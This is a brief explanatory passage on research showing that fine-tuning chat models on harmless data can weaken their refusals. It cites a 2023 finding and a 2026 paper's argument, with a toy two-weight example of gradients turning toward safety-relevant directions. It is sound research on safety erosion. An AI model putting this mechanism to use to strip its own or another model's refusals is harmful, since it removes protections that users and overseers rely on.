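In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chat models on harmless data could make them more likely to follow harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning follows gradients rather than random directions, and gradients tend to point in directions that strongly affect a model's answers. These may overlap with the directions that control refusals.

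*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can damage safety even if it starts out perpendicular to every safety-relevant direction, because the gradient can turn towards those directions as the weights move. For example, suppose fine-tuning minimizes −w₁ − w₁w₂, starting with both weights at zero, and the loss of safety is w₂². At first the gradient has no component along w₂. But after a short training time t, w₁ is about t, which creates a slope along w₂, and w₂ has moved to about t²/2. The loss of safety is then about t⁴/4, so doubling the training time makes it about 16 times as large. Adding billions of weights that affect neither loss would make a random update less likely to disturb w₂, but it would not change the path of gradient descent.
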